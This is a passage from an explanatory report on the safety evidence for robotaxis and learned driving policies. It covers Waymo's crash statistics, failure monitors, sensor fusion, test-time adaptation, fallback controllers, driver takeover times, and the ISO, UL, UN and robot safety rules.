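Suppose robotaxis drive 100 million miles and meet a stopped school bus once every 20,000 miles, or 5,000 times. They illegally pass the bus 1 time in 50, while human drivers would do so 1 time in 500. One illegal pass in 1,000 injures a child. The overall injury-crash rates are the ones Waymo has published, 0.67 per million miles for its cars and 3.77 for human drivers.

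| Over 100 million miles | Robotaxis | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal passes | 100 | 10 |
| Children injured as a result | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| All injury crashes | 67 | 377 |

In this example, the robotaxis are ten times as dangerous as human drivers around school buses but have 82 per cent fewer injury crashes overall. If Waymo fixed the fault completely, the robotaxis' injury crashes would fall from 67 to 66.9. Even if all 100 violations injured a child, the robotaxis would have 167 injury crashes, still less than half the number for human drivers.

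It is unknown whether Waymo's cars do worse than human drivers around school buses. Before deciding on the recall, the company's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, but the recall report does not give the figures.

A crash can appear in the statistics even when the car made no clear error. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo reported minor injuries, and NHTSA (2026) is investigating. A careful human driver might have avoided the child or might have hit them harder, but the event adds the same amount to the crash rate either way.

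### One policy in thousands of cars

When a human driver misreads a closed lane, the next driver usually gets it right. Human errors also cluster when drivers face the same conditions, as in the glare on the Arizona motorway. But Waymo's cars run largely the same software, so if one mishandles a situation, others that meet it are likely to do the same, as when seven cars in effect all made the same mistake by driving between the cones on 18 May.

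This weakens the statistics, because the rule of three and the intervals above assume that crashes happen independently. If crashes came in groups of seven, the average number of crashes could be the same, but the standard deviation would be √7, or about 2.6, times as large, and the intervals would have to be wider to match. Waymo's injury crashes probably do not cluster like that, since they involve many different cities, dates and other drivers. Conditions that the fleet has not met are a greater concern. In the first ice storm, hundreds of cars could make the same error within an hour, and 271 million miles in places without much snow would not have revealed the problem beforehand.

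A shared policy also makes repairs faster. Waymo took 12 days to install the school-bus fix in every car, and it imposed the flood restrictions on the whole fleet on the day of the incident. But an update can spread a new fault just as widely. Waymo's comparison combines all the software versions it has used without a driver, and most of the miles were driven on versions older than the current one. Waymo had already driven well over 50 million driverless miles when it released the software behind the school-bus violations, but those miles could not reveal a fault introduced by the new release.

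## Evidence on safeguards, and what standards ask developers to show

Waymo's low injury rate depends partly on the safeguards around its learned networks. Other developers need safeguards too, because no known training method, including adversarial training, more varied data and pretrained features, protects a policy against every change. Safeguards can reduce how often a policy's errors go uncaught, but they don't make the policy less fragile.

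### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

A monitor runs alongside the policy and computes a score that should rise when the policy is likely to fail. Some monitors measure the policy's uncertainty, for example by how much several separately trained copies disagree. Others use an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild ordinary driving pictures. It rebuilds a foggy street less accurately than a familiar one, so the rebuilding error can serve as the score. When the score exceeds a chosen threshold, the car warns the driver, slows down or switches to a fallback.

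Stocco, Weiss and colleagues tested an autoencoder monitor called SelfOracle in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2020). It predicted 77 per cent of a simulated car's collisions and road departures, up to six seconds ahead. *ThirdEye* (2022), which scores the parts of the image that the steering network relies on, predicted 98 per cent, up to three seconds ahead. In both studies the researchers added bad conditions, so danger was common. False alarms are a much bigger problem on real roads, where danger is rare.

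As a made-up example, suppose 1 in 10,000 ten-second stretches of driving is dangerous for the policy. A million stretches, or about 2,800 hours of driving, would then include 100 dangerous ones. The table compares two thresholds for the same monitor.

| | Sensitive threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous stretches caught | 95 | 60 |
| Dangerous stretches missed | 5 | 40 |
| False alarms | 9,999 (1% of ordinary stretches) | 100 (0.01%) |
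| Share of alarms that are real | 0.9% | 37.5% |
| Average time between false alarms | 17 minutes | 28 hours |

With the sensitive threshold, more than 99 per cent of the monitor's alarms are false, but in a test where half the stretches are dangerous, 99 per cent of its alarms would be real. Readers can therefore learn little about a monitor's usefulness from its published detection rate unless they also know its false-alarm rate and how often danger occurs.

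The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on how the car responds to them. Easing off the accelerator every 17 minutes might be tolerable, but braking hard on a motorway that often would not be. Developers could require two alarms in a row before the car responds, which would cut the false alarm rate from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent if successive false alarms were independent. They usually aren't, because whatever caused the first one, such as an odd shadow, stays in view. Waiting for the second alarm also uses up the warning time.

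Developers can limit a monitor's false alarms by setting its alarm threshold at a score that only 1 per cent of recorded ordinary drives exceed. This works for drives similar to the recorded ones, but it does not guarantee how many dangerous situations the monitor will catch.

Unfamiliarity is also an imperfect sign of danger, so monitors that detect it can raise false alarms or miss real hazards. A purple bus, for example, is unfamiliar but harmless. The planner PlanT 2.0 failed at simulated construction sites when researchers removed the traffic cones, yet a monitor might not flag a road without cones as unusual. A monitor that uses the same cameras as the policy can also fail when the policy does, as Tesla's degradation detection apparently did.

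### Additional sensors

A car with radar may still detect a vehicle that fog or glare hides from its cameras. *RoboDriveVLM* measures how much extra sensors help a vision-language model that plans a car's path. One version uses only cameras. Another adds radar and a laser scanner, and software turns their readings into overhead images that the model can process. The researchers simulated six conditions by altering the camera images from recorded drives and, except in darkness, the laser data. The table gives the percentage of planned paths that would have hit something. The last column adds a form of self-adjustment described below.

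| Condition | Cameras only | With laser and radar | With laser, radar and adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Darkness | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Excess brightness | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Snow | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Fog | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Rain | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Motion blur | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

The extra sensors lowered the collision rate by an average of 27 per cent across the altered conditions. They also lowered it by 22 per cent on unchanged data, so much of the gain is a general improvement rather than extra robustness. The collision counts are also small. Each condition has 5,689 test moments, so a collision rate of 0.18 per cent is about ten collisions.

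The three-sensor model had its highest collision rate in darkness, even though the laser data was unchanged because a laser scanner supplies its own light. The model apparently still depended on the cameras, and an extra sensor helps only if the network has learned to use it when the others fail.

The model also needs a written prompt, which is another possible point of failure. When the researchers deleted words from the prompt to imitate lost data, the three-sensor version's collision rate rose to 0.63 per cent, far higher than in any of the simulated weather conditions.

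The rule for combining sensors matters as much as their number. If a camera and a radar each miss 1 obstacle in 100 independently, a car that brakes when either detects something misses 1 in 10,000, but it also brakes for the false alarms of both. A car that brakes only when both detect something has fewer false alarms but misses about 1 in 50, twice as many as with one sensor. Tesla's emergency braking required agreement between camera and radar at the time of the Delray Beach crash. Real sensors don't fail fully independently, since wet snow can cover both.

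### Policies that adapt during use

In test-time adaptation, a network adjusts its own parameters to new conditions without being given the correct answers. The model in *RoboDriveVLM* computes one path from its cameras, one from its laser scanner and one from all its sensors. It then trains itself towards the path it gives the highest probability, so if that path is wrong, it learns the mistake. This adaptation lowered the collision rate in all six altered conditions. The average distance from the human driver's path shrank in darkness but grew slightly in the other five, for example from 0.41 to 0.44 metres in fog. The adaptation ran on 32 sample scenes before testing, not continuously during a drive.

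*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* tests a method that adapts from frame to frame. It changes only the numbers that rescale signals inside the network. The paper gives their average share of all parameters as 0.11 per cent, but its own counts, such as 30,208 of 131.8 million in the planner UniAD, imply about 0.01 per cent. Each update has two aims:

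- to make the network's detections more confident;
- to make its earlier plan agree better with where the car actually went.

The method keeps an update only if it improves the second measure, and it prevents the parameters from moving far from their recent average.

The researchers applied severe image noise, weather and other disturbances to recorded drives, then measured how much of the lost performance the method recovered. These are averages over six planners:

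| Disturbance | Increase in path error recovered | Increase in collisions recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Image noise | 36.4% | 30.0% |
| Fog | 57.6% | 23.3% |
| Snow | 26.0% | 19.9% |
| Brightness | 24.7% | 32.2% |
| Wrong position and heading, with motion blur | 22.0% | 30.4% |

Most of the damage remained after adaptation. UniAD's collision rate rose from 0.29 to 0.95 per cent under image noise, and adaptation brought it down to 0.72 per cent. On average, adaptation reversed about 25 per cent of the increase in path error under noise, excluding one planner that inflates the average because it had lost hardly any accuracy. On NAVSIM, seven planners recovered an average of only 9.3 per cent of their lost score.

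The updates need modest computing time, at 19.9 milliseconds per frame on average, though the tests used data-centre processors. A car at 100 km/h travels about half a metre in that time. UniAD needed 47 milliseconds.

The method probably looks better on recorded drives than it would in a car. A human drove the recorded routes, so the planner compares its earlier plan with the path a competent driver took. When the planner controls the car, the car roughly follows the plan, so even a bad plan can match where the car went.

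The closed-loop results fit this concern. The researchers tested five policies on ten Bench2Drive routes with severe image noise.

| Policy | Score, clean | Score, noise | Score, noise and adaptation | Routes with collisions: clean / noise / adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 55.3 | 38.7 | 43.7 | 50% / 70% / 70% |
| TCP-traj | 54.6 | 52.1 | 56.0 | 60% / 70% / 60% |
| SparseDriveV2 | 82.6 | 40.6 | 45.3 | 20% / 80% / 80% |
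| TransFuser++ | 73.4 | 50.0 | 59.3 | 30% / 70% / 40% |
| SimLingo | 89.0 | 68.6 | 74.2 | 20% / 40% / 30% |

Every score rose, but two policies had as many collisions as before. The test used only ten routes, so a single route changes the collision rate by ten percentage points. Where the researchers had tried several configurations, they reported the one that scored best after adaptation, which favours the method.

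Adaptation can also fail when it learns from inaccurate data. When simulated errors in UniAD's position and heading reached 4 metres and 10 degrees, adaptation no longer reduced its path error, because the record of where the car had gone was wrong. Adaptation also creates a problem for safety engineers, because a policy that keeps changing its parameters is no longer exactly the one they tested.

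### A simpler controller in reserve

*Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Lui Sha, 2001) describes the Simplex design, in which a complex controller runs the machine as long as a simple, verified controller could still bring it to safety. A switch checks this continuously and hands control to the simple controller before recovery becomes impossible. Engineers have to verify the simple controller and the switch, but not the complex controller, which can be a learned policy.

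For a car approaching an obstacle, the simple controller might just brake. With speed v, braking deceleration b and a delay τ before the brakes act, the switch has to intervene when the gap shrinks to

d = vτ + v²/(2b)

At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a delay of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 7 m/s² on a dry road, the stopping distance d is about 35 metres. If rain reduces the deceleration to 4 m/s², the car needs 56 metres to stop. A switch that correctly calculates d but still assumes a dry road would intervene at 35 metres, and the car would hit the obstacle at about 47 km/h.

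The switch therefore has to measure the car's speed, the distance to the obstacle and the available grip without relying on the network it guards. If a camera network fails to detect a pedestrian and the switch takes its list of obstacles from that network, the verified brake never activates. The US Air Force's automatic ground-collision system for the F-16 avoids this problem by comparing the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain, but no stored map can show a car where pedestrians will be.

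Even with good information, a safeguard can fail because it acts too late. In *SOTER*, Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) flew a simulated drone with this kind of protection for 104 hours. The safety controllers took over and prevented a failure 109 times, but the drone also crashed 34 times. In each crash, the system had correctly switched to the safety controller, but the computer didn't run it soon enough. The researchers expected an operating system with guaranteed timing to prevent this.

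The most common backup of this kind in cars is automatic emergency braking. It usually relies on learned perception, and in the IIHS data it makes almost no difference to pedestrian crashes on dark roads.

### When stopping is dangerous

A driverless car that can't continue should reach a minimal-risk condition, which usually means stopping. The safest place to stop depends on whether there is a clear shoulder, traffic behind the car or railway tracks, which the car may no longer be able to detect. The car must also be able to detect whether someone is underneath it, as the Cruise crash showed.

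Stopping in a motorway lane shifts some of the risk to the drivers behind. At 65 mph, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 0.7 g needs about 105 metres to stop. The glare or fog that disabled the car's cameras may also keep that driver from seeing the stopped car at that distance. Slowing down gradually gives following drivers more time but keeps a car with impaired sensing moving for longer.

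A fallback can also fail because too many cars need it at once, a problem that assessing one car at a time would miss. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo had designed its cars to treat an unlit signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm. The requests came in faster than staff could answer them, stationary cars blocked junctions, and Waymo suspended its service. The cars had still handled most of the driving, and the company said they had crossed more than 7,000 unlit junctions that day.

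### The seconds a supervisor needs

*Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to take over from automation. Drivers who held a phone or were looking at something else took longer, and drivers responded faster to a sound or vibration than to a purely visual warning. Tesla removed the chime from its degraded-visibility alert in 2024.

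These times run only to the driver's first response. Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) gave drivers in a simulator either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Those given five seconds reacted sooner but generally handled the situation worse. When nothing was urgent, drivers in a simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton (2017) took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control, so an average doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take, and they matter most for safety.

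At 65 mph, a driver who takes over 2.7 seconds after a warning and then brakes at 0.7 g needs 140 metres to stop, so the warning has to come at least 4.8 seconds before the car would reach an obstacle. A driver who takes over after six seconds needs 236 metres, and so 8.1 seconds of warning.

Some actual warnings left far less time. In AAA's night tests, the Chevrolet Malibu didn't always warn the driver, and when it did, the warning left 0.8 to 1.4 seconds at the car's speed. The warning in Uber's test car in Tempe left 0.2 seconds, and any alert in the low-visibility Tesla crashes came immediately before the collision. A driver who waits for a warning this late can't prevent the crash, so drivers have to notice the danger first.

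Keeping drivers' eyes on the road may not be enough to prevent crashes either. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues had 76 people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track for about half an hour. The car ahead then moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a large bag, and the automation did not respond. Twenty-one drivers, or 28 per cent, hit the object although they were looking at it. Some had received explicit instructions about the system's limits, and reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. They apparently expected the car to deal with the obstacle.

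IIHS researchers (2024) followed 14 people who drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month and covered more than 12,000 miles. The car issued 3,858 attention warnings. Drivers usually responded within about three seconds by nudging the wheel. They had learned to trigger the sensor quickly, but nudging the wheel does not prove that the driver is watching the road.

Improving a policy can make it harder to supervise. Drivers stay alert and get practice when the policy makes a dangerous error every 100 miles, but if it makes one every 10,000 miles, many drivers will go most of a year without seeing one. The improved policy makes a hundredth as many errors, but if drivers miss 20 per cent of them instead of 1 per cent, the number of uncaught errors falls only to a fifth of its earlier level.

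### What ISO 21448 and UL 4600 require

Standards can require developers to show that such safeguards work. ISO 21448 (2022) addresses natural changes most directly. Developers must search for triggering conditions, such as low sun on a wet road, and for the system weaknesses that turn them into dangerous behaviour. The standard divides scenarios into four groups by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers reduce known hazards by changing the design, narrowing the operational design domain or improving the fallback, and then test the result. They search for unknown hazards with methods such as long road trials and randomly varied simulations.

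Under the standard, developers must set and justify their own limit for acceptable risk. The standard doesn't itself require government approval. A manufacturer may hire an outside assessor, and a regulator or customer may ask for the evidence.

Unknown hazards are the hardest part because nobody can list them, but statisticians can estimate how often new ones will turn up. Suppose a test fleet records 2,000 surprises, of which 300 are of a kind that occurred only once. By a method Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed, the estimated chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind is about 300/2,000, or 15 per cent. This estimate holds only for the roads and seasons the fleet covered.

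Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that fixing surprises one at a time may never be enough. If there are thousands of kinds of surprise and each is very rare, removing the ones testers found hardly reduces how often surprises happen overall. Putze and colleagues' criticism of the standard's worked example concerns hazards that are already known.

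Koopman was also the main author of the first draft of UL 4600, a US standard for products that operate without human supervision. The standard came out in 2020 and has since been revised. It requires a safety case, a structured argument that links claims to evidence. A developer might claim that the car is acceptably safe in rain, divide this into claims about detecting pedestrians, estimating grip and pulling off the road in a downpour, and support each with test results. The developer also has to define measurements that would show if a claim was wrong once the cars are in service.

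The standard covers weather, sensor faults, gaps in training data and changes in the environment, so it requires evidence about natural changes. But it sets no minimum score for driving in fog. An assessor independent of the development team must check the safety case, but the assessor need not be a public authority. The standard is voluntary in the United States unless a law or contract requires it.

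Critics of safety cases, such as the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, warn that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence. The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing fourteen people. The official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the dangers that led to the fire, partly because the people preparing it assumed the aircraft was safe. The equivalent mistake for a learned policy would be to present thousands of good results in ordinary rain as evidence that the policy works in all rain.

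### The UN rules for automated driving

In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global rules for automated driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes two versions, a UN Regulation and a Global Technical Regulation. The UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals. These include the EU, Japan and South Korea. The Global Technical Regulation is a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China, and each country decides whether to put it into law.

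The binding version is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent it to governments on 30 July. It will be considered adopted unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object within six months, by the end of January 2027.

Both versions cover systems at Level 3 and above, which do all the driving in their operational design domain. The manufacturer must show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer also needs a safety management system, a safety case, and evidence from simulation, track and road tests. After sale, it must monitor the cars and report significant safety events.

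The rules require evidence about natural changes only indirectly, through audits of whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. No standard glare or fog test decides the outcome. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft template prescribed no single performance metric. According to UN session reports on GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Fixed tests make cars easier to compare, but manufacturers can tune a car to pass them, as Kidd and Spivey warned about identically dressed dummies.

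A national approval authority reviews the safety case before the car goes on sale under the binding version, while a designated assessor may be the reviewer under the template, depending on the country. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already sets out a separate EU approval procedure for fully automated vehicles, which combines tests with the manufacturer's documents and an assessment of its safety management.

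US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the country had no federal safety rule specifically for automated driving in May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. NHTSA asked the public in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) whether the draft regulation was technically sound and compatible with US standards. A country that decides it can't adopt the regulation has to explain why in writing.

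Draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* lets manufacturers explain how they apply the "competent and careful" benchmark and does not presume that any one approach is better. A company might compare overall crash rates or performance in each situation. Waymo's cars would do very well on overall crash rates, but their record around stopped school buses could count heavily against them if each situation were compared separately.

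The US consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026), which commented on the draft's technical merit and safety value, wants clear, enforceable rules and says automated systems "should be evaluated as drivers, not merely as vehicle features" (reported in Collision Repair Mag's *U.S. ADS Oversight*). The international motoring federation FIA supports the rules but calls them the start of an evolving framework rather than definitive validation of the technology (*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, 2026).

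The rules also exclude driver-assistance systems, so they do not cover Tesla's FSD (Supervised). A separate UN regulation, published on EUR-Lex, covers these systems and states that they never replace the driver, who remains responsible for controlling the car. But the takeover experiments show that people can't always take control in time.

### Rules for industrial and humanoid robots

The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which ISO revised in 2025. Its two parts cover the robot and its installation. Manufacturers and installers assess the risks of foreseeable use and misuse, then add protective functions such as emergency stops, speed limits and scanners that stop the arm when someone approaches. For robots that work next to people, the standard now includes limits on contact force, such as 140 newtons (roughly the weight of 14 kilograms) for pressing a hand against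 a surface.

A common reliability target for a protective stop function is less than one dangerous failure per million hours. This target covers faults in the stop function, not wrong movements by the policy. ISO 10218 doesn't require tests of how a learned policy behaves when someone moves its camera or dims the lights. Standards for safety scanners do include tests with interfering light, so the evidence on how natural changes affect the system is about the safeguard, not the policy.

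Force limits and scanners work less well when the danger comes from what the robot is holding. A knife can injure someone at a force well below the limit for blunt contact, and a robot that pours boiling water in the wrong place can scald someone without touching them. Risk assessors have to identify such cases, but a general-purpose robot may be given tasks that nobody assessed.

In Europe, manufacturers can declare compliance themselves for most robots. From 20 January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation requires an outside body to assess safety functions that use machine learning with self-evolving behaviour. A learned policy that only moves a robot arm, with a conventional safety system around it, doesn't fall under that requirement merely because it is learned. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration has no standard specifically for robots and relies on general workplace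 rules and employers' duty to protect workers from recognised hazards.

Humanoids don't fit these rules well, because a robot that has to keep its balance can't safely lose power. ISO has been drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need to balance, including those with legs. An IEEE study group reported in 2025 that the field also needed agreed ways to classify humanoids and measure their stability. For homes, the existing standard for personal care robots, ISO 13482, dates from 2014, years before developers began to control household robots with vision-language-action models.
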